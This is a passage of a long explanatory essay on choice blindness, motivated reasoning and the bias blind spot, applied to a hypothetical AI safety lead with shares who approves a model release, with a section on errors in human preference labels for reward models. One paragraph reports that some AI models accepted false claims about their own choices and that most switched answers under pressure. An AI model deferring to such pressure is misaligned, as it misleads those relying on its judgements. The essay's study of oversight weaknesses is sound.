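In most of these experiments, researchers counted a switch as undetected if the participant did not report it, but people may have noticed and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the card trick with a computer task. The 41 participants compared pairs of colour photographs and picked the one they thought had scored higher in a photography competition. In eight of 30 rounds, the computer then displayed the photograph they had rejected. They looked at it for five seconds while a camera measured their pupils, then explained their choice aloud.

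Participants reported 56 per cent of the switches immediately. After explaining the deception, the researchers gave them a sheet with all the pairs and asked which ones the computer had switched. They picked out 115 of 138 switches they had not reported, or 83 per cent, and wrongly picked only about 3 per cent of the ordinary rounds. Ten people had reported nothing during the experiment, yet on average they identified almost seven of their eight switches. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for them. One of the ten reacted to the first two switches with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that" but still gave reasons for the choice.

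This is strong evidence that people who don't report a switch may still have noticed it. If the lead's defence of a misattributed decision followed the same pattern, its likelihood ratio would be 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3, and an even chance that the decision was hers would rise to 70 per cent. However, the overall reporting rate can't be compared directly with the 13 per cent from 2005, because people grow more suspicious as switches accumulate, and these participants saw eight switches rather than three. Only 10 of the 41 reported the first switch.

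A participant who later identifies a switch may not have noticed it at the time. They could work it out from remembering that they preferred the lighthouse but had to explain the harbour. The pupil recordings help because they were made before anyone spoke. Surprise is known to widen pupils, and participants' pupils widened more on switched rounds than on ordinary ones, whether or not they reported the switch. A simple rule based on pupil size distinguished switched rounds from ordinary ones 65 per cent of the time, but could not distinguish reported switches from unreported ones.

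Pupils also widen with mental effort, so widening could mean that the brain registered a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it. Philip Pärnamets and colleagues favoured this kind of explanation for their own pupil measurements in 2023, but researchers disagree about what those measurements showed. Vogel, whose thesis advisers included Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall, says pupils hardly differed between unreported switches and ordinary trials. Grassi and colleagues say pupils did widen on unreported switches, though less than on reported ones.

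Grassi and colleagues' second experiment is less favourable to their argument. They showed 23 people black-and-white photographs of women's faces, much like those in the 2005 study. Participants reported 60 per cent of the switches at once, but later identified only 20 of the 68 they had not reported (29 per cent). They may have missed most of the 68, or noticed them and then forgotten which of 30 similar pairs had been switched. Forgetting clearly played a part, because participants later picked out only 53 per cent of the switches they had reported aloud.

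Participants wrongly picked about 9 per cent of the ordinary rounds, so some of their correct picks were probably guesses too. If we correct roughly for guessing and assume that participants remembered silently noticed switches as well as reported ones, they had noticed about (29 − 9) / (53 − 9) of the unreported switches, or a little under half. The same calculation gives over 90 per cent for the colour photographs. Both estimates may be too high, because people can work out a switch in hindsight, or too low, because saying something aloud makes it easier to remember.

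Vogel has better evidence that people do miss switches. In an online experiment with 200 people, the half who knew nothing about the switches failed to report 58 per cent of them. The other half were told to catch the switches, so they had little reason to keep quiet, but they still missed 24 per cent. Covert detection therefore can't explain the whole effect, at least for unfamiliar faces, though it may explain much of it. Grassi and colleagues concede that their results may not fully apply to experiments with card tricks, which give people more convincing evidence that nothing has changed.

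### Trust in the experimenter

A participant who sees an unexpected face has to decide whether the experimenter or their own memory is wrong. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues varied how competent the experimenter seemed. They interrupted a computer version of the task with a fake Windows error, and an actor posing as a researcher came to fix it. He acted self-assured with some participants and admitted to others that he lacked the skills. Of those who met the incompetent researcher, 44 per cent reported the next switch, compared with 11 per cent of those who met the competent one and 13 per cent of those who saw no error. By the last switch, four rounds later, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

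The researchers found the same pattern when the actor, now posing as a fellow participant, praised or criticised the laboratory in the waiting room. None of the 21 people who heard praise reported the first switch, while five of the 20 who heard criticism did. A third experiment, with 442 people online, varied only the welcome message and found a smaller effect. In all three experiments, the difference shrank or disappeared over later switches.

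Doubt about the experimenter may have made people look more carefully, or it may have made them more willing to complain. Marchant and colleagues think the doubt mainly made an error seem more likely, but they can't rule out that it also made errors easier to report. In the second and third experiments, people who expected incompetence also reported slightly more switches that had not happened, so they had probably become more willing to complain. In either case, someone's acceptance of a record is some evidence of how much they trust whoever keeps it. A safety lead may be slow to challenge the minutes of a company that she regards as careful.

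### Not noticing, not saying and not caring

Suppose the lead recommended waiting for one more test, but the minutes record that she approved the release at once. Months later a board member asks her why she approved it, and she gives a good explanation.

She may not have noticed the error, in which case her explanation is sincere but isn't evidence of why she made her recommendation. Asking for more detail won't help, because she can supply it from the minutes and her general knowledge of the case. Vogel found that people rely on outside evidence of their choices even when it misleads them. In one experiment he diverted participants' mouse cursor to the wrong face, then showed them the face they had wanted. They rejected it in 59 per cent of these trials. The board member needs notes from the time to find out what the lead decided. If the effects on later choices carry over to this case,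 defending the approval could also make the lead more favourable to the next release.

Or she may have noticed and said nothing. She may think the slip in the minutes is harmless, that the board has already settled the matter, or that a correction would embarrass a colleague. Then she knows her own mind but has not been candid with the listener. The board member could have asked "Is this what you recommended?" before asking for her reasons. It would also help if correcting the minutes were as easy as accepting them. Grassi and colleagues make a similar recommendation for experiments.

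Or the lead may have found waiting and releasing almost equally acceptable. Some of Grassi and colleagues' participants described their choice as "a 50:50 decision", or seemed to change their minds when they saw the other photograph. The lead's reasons for releasing may be good, and she may now believe them, but her explanation would not show how close the decision was. In both of their experiments, Grassi and colleagues found that people were more likely to report a switch when they had been more confident in their choice. If the lead had recorded her confidence when she made the recommendation, the board member could better judge how much weight to give it.

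She would probably notice an error as large as this one. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children caught about 85 per cent of switches between familiar brands of chocolate, and another in which people caught almost all changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. Importance and memorability may matter more than payment. A chance to win a voucher did not lead people to report more of the switched photographs, and Vogel notes that people missed switches of jam and tea even when they were going to receive the one they chose. The lead will remember whether she tried to stop a release, but she may not remember whether she rated the fourth of eight test results "concerning" or "acceptable", and she may defend either rating just as easily.

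### Raters who compare AI answers

People who rate AI answers make many small, forgettable choices of this kind. Developers often show raters two answers to the same prompt and record which one the raters prefer. They then train a reward model to predict these preferences by giving each answer a score, and train the main model to produce answers that score highly.

For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of answers to compare. After half of the choices, a page displayed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written justification. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of these 200 switches, or 9 per cent, and 39 of the 50 never objected. When they didn't object, their justifications did not differ in length or timing from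 those they gave for answers they had actually chosen. One person had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the person praised its "specific and accurate information".

Wu sorted the raters' 200 justifications by content, using AI models as coders and checking their work by hand. Only 42 clearly drew on the switched answer, so the 91 per cent should not be read as a rate of confabulation. Another 69 fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, and 71 were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". Wu treats the 69 as a sign of implicit memory, but someone who wrote from memory without reading the new page would produce the same result. Nine people who had never objected described the switching in a questionnaire afterwards, so some raters noticed it without saying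 so at the time. Some may also have had little preference between the answers. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50, so many of the pairs were probably close.

Wu argues that it makes no difference to training if raters notice that a recorded choice isn't theirs but say nothing, because a rating platform records labels, not private doubts. This is true of the labels, but whether raters notice matters for the remedy. A button marked "This is not what I chose" could recover many errors if raters notice them and stay silent, but hardly any if they don't notice.

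The 9 per cent figure also doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because Wu switched the answers after the participants had chosen, and an ordinary platform would already have stored the correct choice. The experiment shows that raters are poor at catching errors that arise later, for example from a software fault. Wu mentions one such fault, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of ratings produced by an AI model. People discovered the bug only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

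To see why developers might overlook such errors, consider how a reward model learns. In the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 90 per cent of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. If a fault then reverses 16 per cent of the labels at random, the share favouring A falls to 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16, or about 77 per cent, and the gap falls to about 1.2. The reward model still ranks A first, so a developer who checks only the rankings will not notice that the gap has shrunk by almost half.

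Wu found much the same when reversing labels in a public Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. Reversing 16 per cent of the labels halved the average gap in a small reward model, while a larger one required 33 per cent. Reversing 10 per cent lowered the small model's ranking accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the labels on the closest 30 per cent of pairs nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while reversing them on the clearest 30 per cent left it largely intact. This is worrying because people are probably least likely to catch errors in close pairs. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half of the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, as expected, because such labels contain no information.

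These results have clear limits. The participants were crowdworkers, and professional raters may do better. Many platforms keep both answers on the screen, which would make a switch easier to spot, and most do not ask for written justifications. Both reward models were much smaller than those companies typically use, and Wu did not train a full AI system on the damaged labels.

Replacing the raters with AI models might not solve the problem. Wu told 15 models from 2024 and 2025 that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false statement between 4 and 33 per cent of the time. When Wu reported a model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, most models changed their choice in the great majority of cases.

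### Whether raters' labels express preferences

Even when a platform records every choice correctly, the rater may have had no real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine ratings. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related on several issues. Many apparently had no settled opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

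Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such empty answers from preferences that people construct on the spot, which may depend on the question's wording or the order of the options. A rater can also have a firm preference about something other than what the developer meant to ask. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If the developer treats their disagreement as a difference in values, it may train separate models for them when a clearer question would have resolved the disagreement.

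To find out how much this matters, they removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets of human ratings. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The results therefore depend heavily on which raters a developer includes. The remaining verdicts are not necessarily more correct, because inconsistent raters may also hold different values from the rest, and removing them would exclude those values as well as the noise.

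Their argument allows for many sound labels. When one answer is clearly better, raters probably have a real preference. A rater who chooses the same answer in three out of four contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably use. The hardest cases are unfamiliar questions about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or gives appropriate advice on a controversial subject. These are often the cases where developers most want human judgement.

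Developers can test for stable preferences by repeating some questions in a later session, rewording them or changing the order of the answers. The same tests would work for the safety lead's ratings of test results, but they would miss consistent errors. A rater who always misreads "helpful" in the same way will pass, and so will a reviewer whose stake biases every judgement in the same direction.

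## How a personal stake changes judgement without being noticed

The safety lead's shares could bias her even if she is trying hard to be fair. To judge how likely this is, a listener has to know how wanting an outcome can change someone's judgement without their noticing, and how large the change tends to be.

### The need for a justification

Most research on motivated reasoning starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), which distinguishes between wanting to be accurate and wanting to reach a particular conclusion. People who want to be accurate rely on the beliefs and methods they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion favour those most likely to produce it. But they can only reach that conclusion if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable.

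In an earlier experiment by Kunda, from 1987, men and women read an article which said that caffeine put women at risk of a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no such difference among the men, who were not at risk according to the article.

Because people need to justify their conclusions, a motive can bias them only so far. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), reports that motivated reasoning is especially common when information is ambiguous, and that people who face enough contrary evidence may eventually give in. If the lead's model had completed every dangerous task, she would have struggled to justify approving it. But it failed most of them, and the testers suspected that it could do more, so she can find good reasons for either decision. Her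 good reasons for approving it are therefore weak evidence that she was unbiased, because on Kunda's account a biased person needs good reasons too.

Kunda thought that any wish about the outcome, including a wish for money, could bias reasoning. Some later researchers think a wish biases reasoning only to the extent that it involves a person's identity, and Hutmacher and colleagues consider the question open. If identity matters in this way, the lead's belief that she works for the responsible company in the industry could bias her more than her shares do.

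### Demanding more of unwelcome evidence

A motive might affect what people remember, what they look for, or how they evaluate what they find. Hutmacher and colleagues report that people remember welcome information slightly better on average and generally prefer to look for it, but that both tendencies vary a lot between studies. People sometimes seek out unwelcome information in order to argue against it. The evidence is clearest that motives affect how people evaluate information.

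In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their own saliva for a fictitious enzyme deficiency, using a strip of paper that was supposed to change colour. It was ordinary yellow paper and never changed. The researchers told some students that a strip that stayed yellow meant they were healthy, and told others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those who got the bad news took about half a minute longer to decide that the test had finished. Roughly half of them tested themselves again, for example by dipping the strip a second time, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others. In another experiment, students who got bad news also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have spoiled it.

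Each of these checks was reasonable and easy to defend. The bias lay in checking one result more than the other. A safety lead could do the same by ordering a second run whenever a model fails a safety test but accepting every pass. Suppose the test wrongly passes a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. If she reruns each failure once, and errors in the two runs are independent, the chance that a dangerous model passes rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36 per cent. Every result in her file would be genuine, and she might remember the reruns as evidence that she was thorough.

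### Choosing the criteria after seeing who benefits

People can also change what they count as important. Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley (2004) asked men to choose a manager for a construction company. Of the two leading applicants, one had more education and the other had more experience. About three-quarters of the men chose the better-educated applicant when they did not know either applicant's sex or when that applicant was a man, but only 43 per cent did when that applicant was a woman. The men cited the applicants' qualifications to justify their choices. About half ranked education as the most important criterion when the man had more of it, but fewer than a quarter did when the woman had more.

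Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) found a similar pattern when people assessed applicants for the job of police chief, some of them streetwise and others formally educated. Participants changed their view of what the job required so that it called for whatever strengths the man had, though they did not think that the men and women had different strengths. When Uhlmann and Cohen had participants commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared. This is good evidence that the flexible criteria helped to cause the biased choices and were not merely excuses people thought of afterwards.

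The participants in these experiments had a preference but no personal stake, so the results show how a stake could work, not that it usually does. If the lead's shares worked this way, they would affect how much weight she gave to the failed tasks and the testers' suspicions, but she could still report those weights correctly.

### Avoiding information and keeping up appearances

Someone who suspects that the facts are unwelcome can avoid learning them. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) let participants either take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, participants knew their own payoffs but not the stranger's. The $6 option was equally likely to leave the stranger $1 or $5, and participants could click a button to find out for free. Only a little over half clicked. Among those whose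 payoffs matched the first version, fewer than four in ten chose the equal split.

Many people who share when the consequences are plain will take more for themselves if they can avoid knowing the consequences. Dana and colleagues called this "moral wiggle room", and the finding has held up well. A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of participants in such experiments chose not to know, and that people acted generously about 16 percentage points more often when they got the information automatically. Some of those who stayed ignorant were probably just inattentive. The experiments also do not show that people are unaware of what they are doing, since anyone who declines the information knows that they declined it. But someone who never asked can later say truthfully that they had no evidence of harm. The same is true of a lead who does not commission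 the one test likely to delay a release.

A fair procedure can give similar cover. In 1997 Daniel Batson and colleagues asked 20 people to assign themselves and another participant to two tasks, one with a chance to win raffle tickets and a dull one with no reward. The researchers provided a coin. Ten people flipped it, and nine of them gave themselves the better task. A fair coin would produce a result at least this favourable only about 1 per cent of the time. The ten who didn't flip the coin gave themselves the better task just as often, but those who flipped it rated their decision as more moral. Batson called this moral hypocrisy, the wish to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifice that being moral requires.

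In a later study, the researchers labelled each side of the coin with the task it stood for, and people who flipped it still favoured themselves. When they sat facing a mirror, which makes people more conscious of their own standards, the flips came out fair. These were small experiments, and some participants may have lied about the coin. But if an AI company commissions an outside review and then decides for itself what the review implies, the review is some evidence that the company wants to look fair, and weaker evidence that its decision was fair.

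### Learning one's side before reading the case

The closest laboratory parallel to the lead's situation comes from experiments on lawsuits, in which researchers randomly gave people a stake and then asked for an honest judgement. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer had pairs of people negotiate over a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the procedure. Both members of a pair read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew that the other had too. Before negotiating, each person wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and predicted the judge's award. A prediction within $5,000 of the actual award earned a $1 bonus.

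They then had 30 minutes to settle. The defendant paid the plaintiff out of $10 provided by the researchers, with each $1 representing $10,000 in the case. The two sides made sealed offers every five minutes, and each round without agreement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. A pair who settled for that amount in the first round would have left with $3.06 for the plaintiff and $6.94 for the defendant. A pair who never settled would have left with $0.56 and $4.44, because legal fees took $2.50 from each.

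The researchers told some people which side they were on before they read the testimony. The others read it, judged what was fair and predicted the award before learning their side. In the first group, plaintiffs predicted an award about $18,600 higher than defendants did, compared with a gap of about $6,900 in the second. Plaintiffs and defendants in the first group also disagreed more about what was fair. Of the pairs who knew their sides first, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the others.

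Although negotiators often exaggerate on purpose, the plaintiffs probably believed their own figures, since a participant who shaded a prediction would have been likely to lose the bonus. The settlement rates are stronger evidence. By the time they negotiated, everyone knew their side and had the same reasons to bluff or hold out. If deliberate tactics had caused the failures to settle, the failures should have been about equally common in both groups. The groups differed only in whether people knew their side while reading and judging the case. Knowing it must therefore have changed how they interpreted the evidence, and they took that interpretation into the negotiation as their honest view. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information.

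*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) had found that strikes in a simulated wage negotiation lasted longer when the two sides' views of fairness were more biased. This could have happened because stubborn people are both more biased and slower to settle. The random timing in the lawsuit experiment also dealt with this problem, because it should have made stubborn people equally common in the two groups.

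The design leaves unclear why the second group did better. They had read the case before learning their role, but they had also committed themselves to a neutral estimate, which may have restrained them afterwards. Autor's working hypothesis, which combines the two explanations, is that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. The lead can't read the test results as if she had no shares. The nearest equivalent would be for her to judge an anonymous file before learning which company's model it described.

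*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a replication of the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis that took account of the new data mostly favoured no effect. The researchers still considered the replication successful, and found that biased weighing of the legal arguments statistically accounted for the whole effect on settlement. Knowing one's side probably does bias people, but the 1995 figures probably exaggerate how much this affects whether they settle.

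The same research group also tried to remove the bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the lawsuit to 98 business students, who were all told which side they were on before reading it. Half of the pairs then had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions averaged $4,676 in the pairs that made lists and $21,783 in the other pairs. Of the pairs that made lists, 4 per cent failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the others.

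The instructions may have caused part of the effect, since they told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect and told defendants that awards are often higher. Participants could have adjusted their predictions for that reason alone. However, the researchers had found in other work that only telling people about the bias changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. These people expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves, which is an example of the bias blind spot.

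### Paying people to be accurate

If people knew how much a role had biased them, they could correct for it when it paid to do so. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this with a fictional company for sale. In one experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents publicly advised the person they represented, then privately gave the researchers a valuation. They were told to make this valuation as impartial as they could, and they earned extra money if it came close to that of a panel of accounting and finance professors.

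The professors valued the company at $14 million. In private, the sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a difference of $7.8 million. When the researchers asked the agents how much their roles had moved their valuations, the sellers' agents admitted to an average of $0.89 million and the buyers' agents to $0.13 million. Together this is about $1 million, or an eighth of the $7.8 million difference. In a second experiment with another 112 people, the agents admitted to about a third of the difference between the two groups.

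The agents knew that their roles had affected them somewhat, and rated the influence near the middle of the scale when asked in general terms, but they underestimated its size. A listener may therefore learn more by asking the lead how much her shares could have influenced her than by asking whether they did, but should expect the answer to be too low. The agents' confidence was no guide to their accuracy either. In the second experiment, 57 per cent of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', and only 25 per cent were right.

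Some of the agents earned a fixed fee, some earned more if their side did well in the sale, and some hoped for a reward from the person they represented. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in bias between these arrangements, and even the agents on a fixed fee were biased. They concluded that accountability to a partisan had influenced private beliefs more than money had. This suggests that an evaluator with no shares may still be biased if she works for the people who want the release. But with only 56 agents divided among six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The sums involved were also only a few dollars, so the result doesn't show that shares worth several years' salary are harmless.

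Being assigned a side can affect people's judgement even when no money depends on it. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) describes a classroom exercise at two leading American law schools. Students worked on a real insider-trading case in groups of three, with one arguing for the government, one arguing for the defendant and one acting as judge. Most learned their role half an hour or less before the argument. Afterwards, in an anonymous survey, they predicted who would win in the Supreme Court. More than 50 per cent of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than 20 per cent of those who had argued against it. The student judges were in between. In two of the semesters, half of the students first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers,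 but the reminder had no detectable effect.

We can roughly estimate from these percentages how often a role changes a person's verdict. If 50 of 100 students predict a government win after arguing for the government, and 20 of the same 100 would do so after arguing against it, then the role changes the prediction of at least 30. It may make no difference to the other 70. But of the 50 who predicted a government win after arguing for it, at least 30, or three in five, would have predicted something else if they had argued the opposite side. A verdict that goes against the speaker's interest is much less open to this doubt. The lead's situation is milder in one respect, because without the shares the lead would have no stake rather than the opposite one.

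### Deceiving oneself in order to persuade others

Inaccurate beliefs are usually a disadvantage, but William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed in 2011 that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Liars may give themselves away through nervousness, signs of self-control or the mental effort of keeping track of both the truth and the lie. Someone who believes the falsehood avoids these problems, and can expect milder punishment if others discover the falsehood, because the error looks honest.

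The theory predicts that people become more biased when they expect to have to persuade somebody. In an experiment published by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele in 2019, people took an intelligence test, and some then learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. These people became more confident about their results, even though the researchers paid them for accurate estimates. Greater confidence also tended to make people more convincing when they met their evaluators.

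Schwardmann, van der Weele and Egon Tripodi later studied international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. After preparing their speeches but before the debate began, debaters held factual beliefs that favoured their assigned side and gave more money to charities aligned with it. Hearing the other team's arguments did not make the two sides' views converge. This evidence is impressive because the debaters were practised at arguing for positions they had not chosen.

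Persuasion may not fully explain self-deception. People are poor at detecting lies, scoring about 54 per cent in typical experiments where guessing would give 50, so liars seem to have little need to deceive themselves. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that such experiments mostly involve strangers and trivial lies, and so underestimate how often people get caught in ordinary life. The students who dipped their strips again had nobody to convince, which suggests that people also deceive themselves for comfort. In the lawsuit experiment, the bias made both sides poorer. Defenders of the theory can answer that a tendency may be useful overall and still do harm in a particular case, but this answer makes the theory hard to refute. A simpler explanation for the debating results is that anyone who spends a quarter of an hour thinking of arguments for one side will find that side more convincing.

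Both explanations predict that preparing to persuade others changes what a person believes, so it matters less to a listener which one is right. If the lead spends a week writing a public case for the release, she will probably believe in it more by the end, so her sincerity then is not independent evidence for the case.

### How much prior beliefs can explain

The main objection to research on motivated reasoning is that people who want different conclusions usually also start with different beliefs. Someone who doubts a surprising result more than an expected one may be rational. In the saliva test, for example, most healthy students would be surprised to learn that they had a deficiency, and a surprising reading is a good reason to repeat a test.

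Suppose two reviewers with no stake see the same alarm from a test that flags dangerous models. Both think there is an 80 per cent chance that the test works, in which case it flags every dangerous model and no safe one. If it is broken, it flags half of all models at random. The first reviewer initially puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 10 per cent, the second at 50 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the test is broken, given the alarm, is

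P(broken | alarm) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × P(dangerous))

The first reviewer now puts the chance that the test is faulty at 0.1 / 0.18, or 56 per cent, and the second puts it at 0.1 / 0.5, or 20 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from what they believed before, though an observer might accuse the first of explaining away bad news.

Hutmacher and colleagues accept that this is a serious problem for much of the research, particularly on politics, where people's wishes and beliefs nearly always coincide. They describe an attempt by Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto (2024) to separate the two. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the methods of a fictitious study of it. Only some knew the study's results. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to biased judgements. This is helpful but not conclusive, because wanting a policy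 to work may have led people to believe that it does.

A better reply is that the researchers assigned the roles at random. Plaintiffs and defendants in the lawsuit experiment therefore could not have differed systematically in their prior beliefs, and the same is true of the agents and the law students. This means prior beliefs can't explain why their judgements diverged. But they may well explain part of the difference between an AI company's safety lead and an outside critic, because each chose a job that suited what they already believed.

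Even when roles are assigned at random, the bias may arise without a wish for a particular conclusion, because people tend to fit evidence into a coherent story and their role may determine which story they start with. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, investigated how far such "coherence effects" explain the bias in legal roles. Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning", citing their observation that the bias continues after people give up the role, when they no longer have a reason to distort their view. The agents who valued the company for a fixed fee also fit this explanation. The coffee drinkers fit it less well, since nobody had asked them to argue for anything.

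The broad finding that people judge welcome information more favourably is robust. Hutmacher and colleagues report that it has recurred with many subjects, designs and measures, although they would like more systematic replications of the central experiments. Narrower claims are less certain. Critics have argued that one well-known result, that people change their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad, may be a statistical artefact. Researchers also disagree about whether people who reason well are less biased or just better at defending what they already think, so the lead's intelligence and training do not justify exempting her.

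A listener should trust the lead's verdict about equally whether a wish or a role causes her bias, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is her shares, she could sell them. If she is biased because she has spent months preparing the release and thinking of reasons for it, selling them would change very little, and the company would need a reviewer who had not worked on the release.

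## How much a claim of impartiality should count

The safety lead may not only explain her decision but also say that she was impartial. Research on people's blindness to their own biases suggests that people swayed by their stake in a decision would say this almost as often as people who weren't, so her claim would be weak evidence that she was impartial.

### Seeing bias in other people

Pronin, Lin and Ross first described the effect in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for successes but blaming failures on circumstances. The descriptions avoided the word "bias". The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each tendency, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

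Students at a selective university may reason better than the average American, so in the next survey 30 students compared themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank, with students rating their own bias at 5.05 and their classmates' at 5.85, and it was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. The students claimed no advantage over their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take. Pronin and colleagues argued that people notice failings like these, for example when they miss a deadline, whereas a biased judgement feels like any other.

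A third survey, of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, covered more biases. The travellers thought they were less susceptible than other travellers to biases that are hard to notice in oneself and to biases that reflect badly on a person, but not to the rest. The survey could not separate the effects of these two qualities, because the biases that are hard to notice were mostly the embarrassing ones. A bias caused by the lead's shares would be both hard to notice and embarrassing.

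These samples were small. Prasad Chandrashekar, Siu Kit Yeung and colleagues later repeated the survey with 969 people, after publicly registering their plans, and people again rated themselves as less biased than others. Warren (2019), in *The "bias blind spot" ("everyone else is more biased than me")*, describes the participants as a small group of Hong Kong undergraduates and two larger groups of Americans. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in an atlas of replications, gives the difference as d = −1.00, so the average gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others was as large as the typical spread in that gap. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 84 per cent of people rated themselves as less biased than others.

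The atlas classes the result as "mixed" because people also claimed to have fewer of the other shortcomings, such as procrastination (d = −0.34, or about 63 per cent of people on the same assumption). The original survey of 30 students was probably too small to detect this. So some of the blind spot is probably ordinary self-flattery, which extends to faults that people can easily see. But the gap was clearly larger for biases, as Pronin and colleagues had predicted.

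An overseer who has read about the blind spot may still be unable to correct for it. Pronin and colleagues tested something similar with 91 students, who compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as objectivity and selfishness. Overall, 79 rated themselves better than average. Those 79 then read that most people do this, and said how they would score on the most accurate measures available. Only 24 per cent thought they had been too generous to themselves, while 63 per cent thought their ratings were accurate and 13 per cent thought they had been too modest.

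If about half of the 91 students really were better than average, at least 33 of the 79 who rated themselves better than average were wrong, but only 19 admitted overrating themselves. So at least 14 students had shown a bias, read a description of it and still denied it, although nobody could say which 14.

In their last experiment, Pronin and colleagues had people judge a particular person instead of an average one. The researchers gave 20 pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence, then told a random member of each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. These students then saw both scores and both opinions, read about people's tendency to favour tests they do well on, and rated how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion. On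 a seven-point scale, they rated the influence at an average of 4.30 for their partners and 3.57 for themselves.

Nearly all of this difference came from the students with high scores. They rated the influence on their partners at 5.00 and on themselves at 3.67, while students with low scores rated the two almost equally. People apparently find it easier to suspect someone who rejects bad news than someone who accepts good news. A lead who accepts a reassuring test result is in the same position as the students with high scores, so she and her colleagues may not think to look for bias.

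### Why people acquit themselves

Pronin has proposed two main reasons, besides the wish to think well of oneself, why people see more bias in others than in themselves. The first, described in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007), is that people rely heavily on introspection to assess their own bias, even though bias tends to work outside awareness. They search their thoughts for it, find none and conclude that they were fair. Psychologists call this misplaced trust the introspection illusion. People can't search anyone else's thoughts, so they judge others by their behaviour. The second is the conviction that one sees things as they are, which makes anyone who disagrees look biased.

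The lead may remember working through the test results but not thinking about the share price. An outside critic sees a shareholder approving a model that may be dangerous. The critic may detect a bias that the lead can't, but may also be wrong, because an impartial reviewer could have approved the same model.

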